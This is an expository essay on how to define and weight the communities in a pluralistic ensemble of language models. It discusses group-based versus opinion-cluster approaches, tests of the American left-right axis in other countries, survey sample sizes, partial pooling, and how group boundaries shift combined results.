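Political theory offers a good argument for representing social groups rather than clusters of people with similar opinions. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Jane Mansbridge argued that disadvantaged groups should sometimes have representatives from among their own members, especially where members distrust outsiders or where their interests have not yet developed into known positions. Her second condition applies directly to a pool of models. A survey can sort people only by their answers to its questions, while text that members of a group wrote for one another may contain a grievance that no pollster has asked about. Members of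 a social group can also recognise when a model is meant to represent them and object to it, which is harder for people in an opinion cluster because they usually don't know they belong to it.

Demographic Pluralism, a recent method from Wu and colleagues, tries to start from groups without assuming that their members agree. A language model selects the attributes that suit a question, the system forms every combination of them, and a language model removes the combinations it rates as implausible. For each remaining group, a model writes a persona and then several different perspectives that people with those attributes might hold. The main model answers the question from each perspective, and the system averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

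To test what multiple perspectives add, the researchers limited each group to one. The distance from real national answers rose from 0.211 to 0.314. Within individual groups, which they checked against survey records for 79% of cases, it rose from 0.267 to 0.381. Keeping varied perspectives but dropping the demographic labels usually made the results worse too. The labels therefore carry information, but much of it is lost when each group has only one perspective. The method also depends on the judgment of whichever model does the removing, and Wu and colleagues warn that this step can remove real minorities.

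*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tests how much demographic labels reveal about a person by comparing them with short descriptions of that person's values, which a language model wrote from some of the person's ratings. The descriptions held more usable information about how people rate than the demographic labels did, and they kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings they were based on. Grouping people by their descriptions also explained their ratings better than grouping them by the most predictive demographics.

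The comparison favours the profiles because they draw on the person's own earlier ratings, and a label does not. But a designer who has people's answers has the same advantage and would be unwise to ignore it. The researchers leave it to future work to find out whom the profiles describe badly and whether people feel that a profile represents them.

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer had already made a political argument for starting from opinions in *Discursive Representation* (2008). They proposed that a democracy could represent discourses, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue, as well as people, and imagined a "Chamber of Discourses" with speakers for each discourse. A pool of models built this way would have a model for "growth first" instead of one for mill workers. A mill worker who cares more about the river than the mill would then no longer be represented by a model that favors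 the mill.

Some technical work now follows the same idea. In generative social choice, proposed by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, a language model writes candidate statements, and a selection rule picks a short list so that every large enough group of like-minded people has a statement it supports. Wu and Bodhwani also point to OvertonBench, which tests a model's answers against viewpoints gathered from people.

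### One opinion-first procedure, step by step

Polis is an online consultation platform that Taiwan used when it was working out rules for Uber. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, describe how it and similar platforms find groups without naming any in advance:

1. Participants write short statements on the organisers' topic and vote to agree or disagree with statements by other people.
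2. The software puts the votes in a grid with one row per participant and one column per statement. Agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1, and most squares are blank.
3. Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. If 70% of voters agreed, everyone who skipped the statement gets +0.4.
4. The software compresses the many columns into a few dimensions, so that people who voted alike end up close together.
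5. A clustering algorithm divides the participants into groups, and the organisers look for the statements that set each group apart.

Nobody has to decide in advance that occupation matters more than religion, but the organisers still shape the result through the questions they ask. If no statement mentions factory jobs, mill workers cannot form a group around that issue, however many take part. The result depends just as much on who participates, because the clusters describe only the people who took part. Lequeu and colleagues warn that predicted votes can only complement a consultation whose participants are already broadly representative.

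Someone also has to set the number of clusters. Lequeu and colleagues choose the number with the best silhouette score, which is higher when members of a group are close to one another and far from the nearest other group. This makes the choice repeatable but doesn't ensure that it is politically sensible, since a small dissenting group may lower the score and be merged into a larger one.

Missing votes can substantially change which people are grouped together. In a consultation on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast only 0.4% of the possible votes on 4,366 statements. To test the effect of missing votes, Lequeu and colleagues grouped participants who had cast at least ten votes, then filled in the missing votes using several prediction methods and grouped the same people again. On a scale where 100 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the best method averaged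 22.9 across the consultations. In three smaller consultations, giving the methods more votes per person did not help much.

The test did not include Polis's own averaging rule, and the first grouping may be the unreliable one because it relied on few votes. Either way, a participant's group depends heavily on how the software treats missing votes. Before training a community model on a cluster's members, a team should check whether another method would still group them together.

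Votes also give the team little text to train on. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, started from text instead. They took 1,000 Goodreads reviews of each book, split them into sentences and clustered sentences with similar meanings. They then clustered the reviews by how many of their sentences fell into each sentence cluster. Each resulting perspective comes with the writing needed to train a community model.

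Here too, the designer influences the result by choosing the texts, treating the sentence as the basic unit and choosing the clustering method. The method for sentences sets aside those that fit no cluster, so a point that only a few reviewers make can be lost. Book reviews are also less contentious than abortion or immigration. When Majer and colleagues had language models write reviews of the same books, some models came close to covering the full range of perspectives, but rarer perspectives still appeared too seldom. A team that asks a model to invent personas for the communities is likely to miss the same kind of view.

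### Combining the two

For most pools, it is better to use social groups to decide whom to ask and opinions to decide which models to train. This fits the advice of Wu and Bodhwani. They consider labels such as age or nationality most defensible for defining and checking a reference population, and warn against assuming that each label has a standard viewpoint.

For the Pakistani question on jobs and the environment, the team would recruit people from different provinces, religions and occupations, include several statements about factory work, and cluster the answers. It would then check how each social group is spread across the clusters. If nearly all the mill workers fall into one cluster, naming that cluster's model after them does little harm. If they are split among three, a single "mill worker" model would present one faction's views as those of all mill workers.

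Models need social labels in two cases. Users of a steerable system will ask for groups such as Catholics or nurses by name, and the system then needs several views from within that group. A small group with a distinct experience may also deserve its own model, even if it never forms a cluster, because, as Mansbridge argued, the questionnaire may not yet include what its members would say.

Where the team uses clusters, it should rerun the procedure on random subsets of participants to see whether the same clusters appear. It should also test whether cluster membership predicts answers to questions not used to form the clusters, and does so better than party or age alone. A cluster that fails these tests is probably a product of one questionnaire, and the team should not train a model to represent it.

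## Testing whether the American left-right axis fits

Any method of forming groups requires some idea of which disagreements matter most. Many pools and bias tests use the American left-right axis, which runs from liberal to conservative. *Modular Pluralism* uses it in its default pool for both news and Reddit. A team can check whether this axis suits its own reference population before it trains anything.

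### Why the American line became the default

Developers use the American left-right axis largely because it is convenient. To train a model on right-leaning text, a developer needs text that someone has already labelled, and the most readily available labels, such as AllSides' ratings, are for American outlets. Bias tests have a similar history. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) complain in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that most of them use English and assume American political culture.

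A line is also easy to score, and anyone can plot the two coordinates that the political compass test produces. Debevc and colleagues worked out the test's hidden scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. When researchers shuffle the order of the options, random guessing averages to the exact centre, so a weak model that answers at random can score as moderate. The centre need not match average opinion in any country, and the statements have hardly changed since 2001.

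Political pressure also encourages AI companies to focus on the American left-right axis. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies responded by using neutrality tests to tune their models, and that the tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic measure only the American liberal-conservative slant. Companies that want American government contracts have good reason to measure the kinds of bias the government is likely to complain about.

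### A complaint about religion as well as politics

The American complaint concerns religion as well as politics, so it is broader than a single left-right axis. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance described the creators of nearly all powerful AI models as "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics" (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). He allowed Elon Musk as a possible exception, and predicted that without accountability to Americans the others would build their worldview into every answer. Zimmermann (2026), in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, reported the speech as a warning about free speech. In an opinion column, *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) replied that Vance had exempted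 the one developer already caught building his worldview into a model's answers.

There is good evidence that models' answers slant politically. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers from five leading models on 20 divisive issues, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned the same way by smaller margins, and Grok hardly leaned on average. The slant varied by issue. Conservatives rated most of the models higher than liberals did on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, and Grok's near-zero average combined a liberal lean on abortion with a conservative one on taxing the wealthy.

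The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives Vance some support on religion, since the models' English answers were far more uniformly secular than people's values. Neither study shows that the developers' beliefs caused this pattern.

A left-right pool can address only the political part of the complaint. Adding right-leaning news may make the answers more conservative on taxes or immigration, but nothing in the design makes them more religious, so a devout Democrat would gain little. To address the whole complaint, a team has to treat religion as its own division and check it separately.

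### What the line gets right

The left-right axis is useful for American questions. Stray and colleagues asked each participant for their own position on four of the 20 issues and looked for the single dimension along which people differed most. They found the liberal-conservative dimension, although their method wasn't designed to look for ideology. A user who asks an American service for "the conservative view" is therefore asking about a real pattern of opinion, and a government that asks whether the service slants left or right should get an answer in those terms.

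Even there, however, positions on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly independent of the left-right axis, and participants often gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. These results are rough because data was missing for four fifths of the combinations of person and issue, but they suggest that someone's view on abortion is a poor guide to their view on unions.

Political elites in many other countries also compete along some version of left and right, but it is harder to tell whether the public's opinions group together in the same way.

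### Culture and economics in 99 countries

If a single left-right axis organised opinion, people with right-wing views on culture would tend to hold right-wing views on the economy too. The largest test of this is *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017), which used World Values Survey answers from 325,802 people, collected between 1989 and 2014 in 229 national samples from 99 countries.

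Within each country, the researchers correlated three cultural measures (abortion and homosexuality taken together, immigration, and women's place in the workforce) with two economic ones (state welfare and private ownership of business). The average correlation was slightly negative for all six pairs. The table shows the share of countries with a statistically significant correlation in each direction, given as a range from the lowest of the six pairs to the highest.

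| Countries | Right-wing views go together | Right-wing views on culture go with left-wing views on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7–21% | 34–58% |
| Formerly communist | 0–7% | 52–84% |
| Others | 10–28% | 23–46% |

Malka and colleagues suggest that many people want both cultural and economic protection. Someone with a low income and a strong need for security may want traditional norms for social stability and a generous state that helps keep their household solvent. In their data, poorer and less educated people tended to be further right on culture and further left on economics.

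The relationships are very small, so they don't show that political views worldwide follow a reversed left-right axis. With age, sex, education and income held constant, the strongest estimated relationship was between views on immigration and business ownership. Moving from one end of the immigration scale to the other went with a shift of about 6% of the length of the ownership scale. In most countries, then, a person's cultural views barely predict their economic views. Some of this weakness may come from the measures, since the two questions behind the welfare measure were only loosely related. Noise of that kind pulls correlations towards zero, though it would not by itself make them negative. The data also end in 2014, and alignments can change.

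Two independent dimensions, culture and economics, produce four broad combinations of views, and a pool of left-leaning and right-leaning models covers only two of them. It leaves out people who are traditional on culture and want more redistribution, and people who are permissive on culture and want a smaller state. Adding a centrist model does not help, because someone who is firmly traditional and firmly in favour of redistribution is not a moderate on either dimension. Choosing communities by party may not help either. Malka and colleagues cite research which found that no party in Western Europe combines traditional culture with left-wing economics.

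The left-right axis fits best among people who follow politics closely in rich, less traditional countries. Among them, the two kinds of right-wing view were unrelated or slightly positively correlated. These people presumably also write a large share of the world's political text, so training data can make the axis look more universal than it is.

### Gains by country and by party

The results in *Modular Pluralism* provide a partial test of how well a pool built on the American left-right axis represents other countries. The pool reduced the distance from survey answers by an average of 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria across four settings, which were the base and chat versions of two main models, Llama 2 and ChatGPT. The table gives the equivalent averages for all seven countries, calculated from the published distances, along with the worst and best settings. A negative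 figure means the answers were less accurate with the pool than with the main model alone.

| Country | Average reduction in distance | Worst setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| France | 23% | 19% | 28% |
| Germany | 22% | 14% | 28% |
| Japan | 20% | 9% | 26% |
| India | 19% | 5% | 33% |
| Argentina | 17% | 3% | 29% |
| Nigeria | 9% | −8% | 24% |

The best settings differ much less than the worst. With the chat version of ChatGPT, the pool helped India more than it helped the United States. One likely reason, which has little to do with politics, is that chat models tend to put almost all their probability on one option. Averaging six answers spreads it out, which brings the result closer to almost any divided population. The pool helped Americans reliably, but with the base version of Llama 2, the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 to 0.296.

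This is fair evidence that the default pool transfers poorly to other countries, but we can't determine how much of the problem comes from the axis, because the texts were American as well as the labels. Nigerian newspapers sorted from left to right might have worked well, or they might have failed because Nigerians disagree along other lines. A test would need to keep the Nigerian texts the same and change only how they are sorted.

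The 12.8% gain for perspectives defined by party is weaker support for a left-right pool than it seems. OpinionQA also records whether respondents call themselves liberal, moderate or conservative, which is closer than party to how the developers sorted their texts. If the axis were responsible for the party gain, perspectives defined by this label should have improved at least as much. By the same calculation, they improved by only 5.8%, less than perspectives defined by sex, income or religion. The differences are a few percentage points of accuracy and could partly be noise.

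### Tests in Sweden, India and Pakistan

Recent studies have applied bias tests in other countries. They measure what general models write or choose, not public opinion, but they show how much a single score leaves out.

Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 107 policy proposals from Swedish voter guides for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They asked six models, as users would, to write about each proposal in Swedish, in forms such as essays and blog posts. Using 77 templates and three framings, they generated 148,302 texts and compared the texts' stances with the positions of the eight parties in parliament.

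The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, which fits the familiar leftward lean, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The models differed more clearly on particular subjects. Grok departed from the other models most on migration, crime and gender, and ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text. A single left-right score would have shown the uncertain lean but missed these clearer differences.

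A single score fails differently for India. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), by Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested six models with pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked which was more plausible. For American parties, the models linked Democrats with 600 positive statements and 43 negative ones, and Republicans with 48 positive and 580 negative. Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had both the most positive and the most negative associations of any Indian party. Averaging these would make the models look neutral about the BJP, when their training data may simply contain more about it than about its rivals. The forced choice also exaggerates the bias that an ordinary user would meet, because few people ask a chatbot which party is more plausibly corrupt.

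In Pakistan, both language and party matter to politics. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave 13 models the political compass test, translated by native speakers into Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. They found that the models were mostly liberal and left-wing, but that their positions and framing were more authoritarian in the regional languages. GPT models, for example, moved from the libertarian left in English to the authoritarian left in Pakistani languages.

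The study also had models write headlines on 11 subjects that matter in Pakistan, including blasphemy laws, language policy and the rights of religious minorities. This improves on an untranslated American test, but the subjects came partly from AllSides, and the score still has only an economic and a social axis. The researchers name federalism as one of Pakistan's most contested issues, and a dispute over how much power the provinces should have does not obviously belong on either axis.

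Debevc and colleagues would interpret the shift between languages differently. They gave the compass test to eight openly available models in 14 languages, testing each model with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details. Language changed the scores, but so did the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format. They concluded that the models apply the same ideological framework in every language, and that their positions within it shift between languages without reflecting distinct cultural reasoning.

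Their wider range of wordings makes this the safer reading for the models they tested. Nadeem and colleagues used different models and languages, so they may have found something that the other study could not. But a more authoritarian score in Sindhi would be evidence about Sindhi speakers only if real Sindhi speakers answered similarly. Until someone makes that comparison, a team should not expect that questioning a general model in Sindhi will give them a model of the Sindhi community.

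### Maximum equal approval needs named sides

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, tried to define neutrality without any general axis. He suggested surveying people on each side of a controversy about whether an answer fairly includes their view. The best answer has the highest level of approval that is equal across all sides, which he called maximum equal approval.

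The 2026 study by Stray and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that an answer receives from the two sides. First discard every answer for which some alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From those that remain, choose the one with the smallest gap:

|s₁ − s₂|

The order of these steps matters. Averaged over the 20 issues, Grok's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with the conservative side and 0.61 with the liberal side. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph scored 0.68 and 0.69. They rank higher because the gap between the sides was just as small and both sides liked them better. This two-paragraph format ranked best on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer ranked best on more than 15%.

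Equal approval has its own drawbacks. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-paragraph answer than for one written from their side, and the researchers attributed such drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. The results also come only from Americans. Still, the method clearly improves on a fixed left-right axis because the sides can change from issue to issue.

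However, s₁ and s₂ are undefined until someone decides who is on each side. Stray and colleagues did this by choosing one "canonical question" per issue from established surveys. For abortion, they separated people who think it should be legal in all or most cases from people who think it should be illegal in all or most cases. That is reasonable for abortion in America, where pollsters have asked the question for decades. In a country where researchers know less about the disagreement, the choice of question could determine the result.

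In an invented example based on the Pakistani question on jobs and the environment, four fifths of the public live in provinces where 75% approve of an answer. The other fifth live in a province where only 30% do, perhaps because the answer leaves out what a new mill would do to their water. If growth-first and environment-first people are spread evenly across the provinces, approval on each side is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 30% = 66%. The score is close to the best American ones, even though most of one province rejects the answer. Using the provinces as the sides would have shown this.

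Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the sides are known. They suggest finding the sides from data, using a method that picks a small set of positions to represent a population proportionally. Their definition also extends to more than two sides, so it can work with opinion clusters.

### A four-step test, tried on Switzerland

A team can check an axis with data that many countries already have:

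1. Take a broad set of questions from the country's own surveys or voter guides, with each person's answers. Questions translated from an American survey will tend to find American divisions.
2. Check whether one dimension accounts for the answers. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the combination of questions on which people differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. See how much of the variation the first component explains, whether it matches left and right, and whether it predicts answers to questions left out of the calculation. Repeat this for people with little interest in politics.
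3. List the divisions that the axis may miss, such as caste, language, region, religion and support for secession. For each one, compare people who have the same position on the axis. If Sindhi and Punjabi speakers at the same point still answer differently, the axis is missing something. If the survey never asked about a division, record it as unknown.
4. Build two pools of equal size, one sorted by the axis and one by the most important division it missed. Compare each pool's errors for every group, because a good average can conceal one group that the pool represents very badly.

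*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) provides Swiss data for most of this. For the first step, Barmettler used Smartvote, a Swiss voter guide whose questionnaire candidates also complete. He analysed how 184 members of the larger chamber of parliament answered 67 questions, leaving out eight budget questions whose format did not suit the method.

The axis does well on the second step. The first component put the six main parties in their conventional left-right order, except for one swapped pair of neighbours (a rank correlation of 0.943). The first two components together explained 66.8% of the variation, so even a two-dimensional map misses about a third of the differences between members. But Malka and colleagues' results suggest that politicians are the people most likely to hold their party's whole package of views, so a team should repeat the analysis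 with ordinary voters before relying on it.

The third step identifies language as a division. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss have a well-documented history of voting differently on European integration, welfare and the army. Welfare is a classic left-right subject, so a model of "the Swiss left" could easily end up representing the German-speaking left. The main model also needs to be checked for consistency across languages. When Barmettler put 48 real referendums to leading models in the four national languages, GPT-5.4 was consistent across languages on 98% of them, but Mistral on only 50%. Switzerland is otherwise an easy case, with no caste system and no strong movement for secession. A team working on India or Pakistan would have more divisions to check and less data.

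Barmettler tested general models and did not build a pool, so the fourth step can only use those models' votes. All 66 models he analysed scored left of parliament's centre on the Smartvote questionnaire. If the left-right axis fits, they should support progressive referendum proposals and oppose conservative ones. Of the 48 referendums, 23 had a progressive proposal and 17 a conservative one. Grok voted no on 21 of the 23 and on 16 of the 17. The left-right prediction gets 22 of those 40 votes wrong, whereas always predicting "no" gets three wrong. For Mistral, the two error counts are 20 and seven.

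The errors also fell unevenly across parties. For the eight models in the main comparison, agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referendums than on the questionnaire, and agreement with the Greens 33 points lower. Agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only six points. Some of this comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes or no, as Barmettler cautions. But the parties the models agreed with most also changed, from those on the left to those in the centre.

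The two models that nearly always voted no suggest an easily overlooked division between people who welcome change and people who distrust it whoever proposes it. Swiss voters who distrust change have no fixed place on a left-right line. On this evidence, designers of a Swiss pool could keep left and right for questions about party politics, but they should also include separate French-speaking and German-speaking models, and survey voters about their attitude to change before deciding whether to model that too.

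## How finely to divide, and how much each group should weigh

A Swiss ensemble that divides both left and right by language has four groups, and dividing each of those by whether people welcome or distrust change makes eight. Each split can reveal a disagreement within the larger group, but it also leaves fewer survey respondents and less text for each new group. If every group has equal weight, splitting also gives some views more influence, although nobody has changed their mind.

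### What a coarse group hides

Suppose half of a country's industrial workers work in steel mills and the other half in fish canneries. 80% of the steelworkers would put jobs ahead of the environment, but only 20% of the cannery workers would, because they depend on clean water. The average across all industrial workers would be 50%, which describes neither group. A single model representing all of them would make industrial workers seem undecided, when in fact the two trades disagree.

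A broad label also makes it easy to mistake part of a group for the whole. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared ways of estimating media use among small segments of the Korean population. One used synthetic respondents, which are language models answering as invented people. The synthetic "teens" were all nineteen, while the survey's teens were aged 10 to 19. In the survey, nineteen-year-olds' use of services such as YouTube and messaging apps differed from younger teenagers' by about 12 percentage points on average, though this figure is rough because only 75 nineteen-year-olds took part. A pool would have the same problem if its model of "young people" were trained only on data from university students.

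### What 2,000 respondents can support

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly a survey runs out of people. Assume that 2,000 respondents form a simple random sample, that they fill every group evenly, and that opinion is split 50–50. The usual 95% margin of error for a group is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of the group giving an answer and n is the number of respondents in it. The last column of the table shows how far apart two groups would be on average, through chance alone, if their members held identical opinions.

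| Division | Groups | People in each | Margin of error (points) | Average chance difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parties | 3 | 667 | 4 | 2 |
| × 4 regions | 12 | 167 | 8 | 4 |
| × 4 religions | 48 | 42 | 15 | 9 |
| × 3 age bands | 144 | 14 | 26 | 15 |

Dividing survey respondents by only four attributes can produce 144 cells, which are nearly useless on their own. Even if the mix of views were the same in every cell, the most favourable cell would typically show about 85% support and the least favourable about 15%. A team that trained a model for each of those two cells, expecting them to disagree sharply, would be modelling sampling noise. Getting a four-point margin of error in every cell would take about 86,000 respondents.

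Real surveys usually have respondents spread unevenly across cells, so some cells have fewer people than an even split would give them. Kim's Korean survey had 8,675 respondents in 14 cells, an average of about 620 per cell, but the smallest cell had fewer than 250.

The same formula gives a rough sample size for testing a proposed split. To test whether two halves of a group differ by 10 points, a team needs about 200 people in each half to bring the margin of error on the gap down to 10 points, and about 400 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The gap should then reappear on other questions. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend reporting the size of every cell, comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions, and testing combinations of attributes that the system has not seen.

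A group may have plenty of text but few survey respondents, or the reverse. If a religious minority writes millions of posts but only 14 of its members are in the national survey, the team can train a model for it but has almost no way to check the result.

### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Statisticians have a good remedy for small cells, called partial pooling. Instead of trusting a cell's own average completely or replacing it with the national figure, they combine the two, relying more on the cell's own data the more respondents it has. One simple version is

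estimate = (y + κm)/(n + κ)

Here y is the number of supporters among the cell's n respondents, m is the average elsewhere, and κ sets how strongly that average influences the estimate. The effect is the same as adding κ people with average views to the cell. The data determine κ, which is large when cells differ from one another by little more than chance would produce.

If 10 of the 14 people in a cell support a measure, its raw support is 71%. With an average of 50% elsewhere and a κ of 30, the estimate is (10 + 15)/(14 + 30), or 57%. For a cell of 400 people with the same raw support, the estimate would be about 70%.

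Pollsters most often use the version called multilevel regression with poststratification. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the steps. Researchers divide the population into cells and fit one statistical model to all the respondents, so that the estimate for young rural Catholics also draws on other young people, other rural people and other Catholics. They then multiply each cell's estimate by the cell's population count, add the results, and divide by the total population.

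Kim compared a model of this family with nine other estimators. Each was applied to samples of 50 to 800 people from the Korean survey and judged against the full survey's figures. With 50 respondents, the model's average error across the 14 cells was 8.8 points, compared with 13.0 for simply averaging each cell. With 800, the errors were 3.0 and 4.7. Kim calculated that partial pooling with 100 respondents was as accurate as simple averaging with about 384. Partial pooling could also estimate a cell with no respondents, although its error for such a cell was 11.1 points with a sample of 50.

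This is strong evidence for pooling, but the survey measured media use, which follows age closely. Opinions may follow the chosen attributes less closely. The method's 95% intervals were also overconfident, containing the full survey's figure only 86% of the time with 50 respondents. Coverage fell to 82% with 800 respondents because the extra data narrowed the intervals without removing the model's bias.

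For a pluralistic system, the more serious objection is that pooling pulls estimates for small groups towards the views of people with similar demographics. If members of a small sect disagree with everyone else of their age, region and religion, 14 respondents will not be enough to overcome this pull. Kim also found that methods ranked differently by average error than by error in their worst cells. A team should therefore publish the raw and pooled figures side by side, and survey more members of any group where the two differ sharply.

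Synthetic respondents, another way to fill empty cells, had no dependable advantage over partial pooling at any sample size in Kim's planned comparisons, and they were clearly worse once the sample reached 400 real respondents. They were more useful as an extra predictor inside the pooled model, where data from the surveyed cells was used to estimate how much weight to give them. With a sample of 50, this cut the error for cells with no respondents by 2.8 points with one language model and 0.8 with another. Kim added that test after the main results were in, so it needs repeating, but it suggests a modest use for a community model whose group nobody has surveyed.

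### Differences that a model invents

Language models, like sampling noise, can create false differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to an American survey and the World Values Survey, and asked how each person would answer. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Gaps between groups were typically two to four times as wide as in reality, and the larger models stereotyped people at least as much as the smallest one did.

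The models also produced false splits. In up to 41% of cases on the world values questions, the simulated groups differed by at least 25 points when the real groups differed by no more than 10. Chance probably produced some of these splits, because there were only about 100 simulated people per question while the human figures came from the full surveys, but it cannot explain the result for banks.

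Chen and colleagues tested general models given a demographic label and make no claim about models trained further on a group's own writing, so their warning applies most directly to systems that invent personas. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), however, simulated respondents correctly predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, on three of the four axes tested. The exception was ideology, which matters to anyone building a political pool.

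Simulations can exaggerate or understate the differences between groups, depending on the method. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compared simulated national samples with real ones. One simulation method made countries too distinct in 33 of 36 combinations of country and model, while another made them too similar in 33 of 36.

The best check for invented differences is to ask the community models questions on which the real groups agree. If two models disagree where their communities do not, the split has made the pool less accurate. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a faithful system has to preserve agreement as well as disagreement. The team should use large groups to choose these questions, since cells of 14 people would appear to differ by 15 points even where the groups agree. Chen and colleagues' thresholds of 10 and 25 points are a reasonable start. The team can then use a second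 set of questions, on which the groups clearly differ, to check whether the models have become too similar.

### Nearly 7,000 subreddits

Some researchers work with far finer divisions than 144 cells. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests 17 general models on 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. In one task, the model reads a profile of the subreddit, a post and about four real comments, and must pick the comment the subreddit liked best. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 40.3%, and GPT-4o scored 38.6%, while guessing would give roughly 25%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are not an upper limit.

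Accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei connect this to the amount of data available about each community. This is plausible, since a model's training data probably includes far more text from a forum with a million members than from one with a few hundred.

But the answer key is probably less reliable for small subreddits too. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so 10 votes for and 5 against looks the same as 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei had to estimate the hidden counts from the share of positive votes on the whole post. A few votes can decide which comment came first in a small subreddit, so even a model that understood the members perfectly would get some answers marked wrong. The test also averages fewer than two questions per subreddit, which is too few to establish how well a model represents any particular one.

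It is also doubtful that a subreddit is a community in the sense a pool needs, because visitors can vote without belonging. Lin and Wei's check for leaked information adds to this doubt. Another task asked models to identify which subreddit had produced a given pattern of votes. When the researchers removed the votes and left only the text, DeepSeek-V3 kept 94% of its accuracy and GPT-4o kept 92%. The models were evidently recognising the subject and wording rather than the members' preferences. A pool divided by subreddit could include two cycling forums that agree about everything, yet have no way to represent a bitter argument about helmet laws within one of them.

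Fine-grained data can still be useful without a separate model for every forum. Lin and Wei trained one small model on the preferences of many subreddits, and it predicted people's survey answers better than the same model given only their demographic details. For small communities, sharing a model this way is more realistic than training thousands of separate models on very little text each.

### How a boundary moves influence

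Dividing groups also changes the combined answer. If a pool has three equally weighted groups, in which support for a measure is 80%, 50% and 20%, the combined figure is 50%. If the developers split the first group into two clones, each still at 80%, and weight all four groups equally, the figure rises to 57.5%, although no one has changed their mind. With ten clones, it would be 72.5%.

This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Modular Pluralism*'s default pool, the left, centre and right have two models each. If the developers found a good collection of left-leaning podcasts and added a model trained on it, the left's share of the weight would rise from 33% to 43%. In the other two modes, a main model given three comments with the same opinion may well present that opinion as the prevailing one.

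Weighting groups by their share of the population solves the problem in this simple case. If each of the three groups makes up a third of the public, each clone gets a sixth of the weight, and the total is 50% again. This weighting fails when people belong to more than one group.

Take 100 people, of whom 50 are rural and 50 are religious. Thirty are both and 30 are neither. Suppose their views on the measure are as follows:

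| | People | Support | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural and religious | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Rural only | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Religious only | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Neither | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Of the 50 rural people, 37 (74%) support the measure, and the same is true of the 50 religious people. A pool with one rural and one religious model, each weighted at 50%, therefore gives 74%. The true figure is 50%, because the pool counts 30 people twice and leaves out another 30. This error is easy to miss, since the weights match the population shares and add up to 100%.

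Adding a model for people who are neither rural nor religious helps. If people who are both count half towards each group, the weights become 35%, 35% and 30%, and the pool gives 54.8%. That is much closer but still too high, because the rural and religious models each blend two kinds of people. Only modelling the four cells separately gives exactly 50%. With ten overlapping labels there would be 1,024 such cells, and there would again be too few respondents.

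A more practical approach is to let users choose their own labels in steerable mode and use a separate set of groups for distributional answers, with each person in exactly one group. Age bands, regions and opinion clusters can all divide people this way.

### Which weights suit which aim

Population shares are not always the right weights. Suppose the three groups with 80%, 50% and 20% support make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the public. Three reasonable schemes give three different results:

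| Scheme | Weights | Combined support | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60%, 30%, 10% | 65% | Estimating what the public thinks |
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50% | Giving each perspective the same prominence |
| Minority-protecting, with a floor of 20% | 53%, 27%, 20% | 60% | Keeping a small group audible while still reflecting size |

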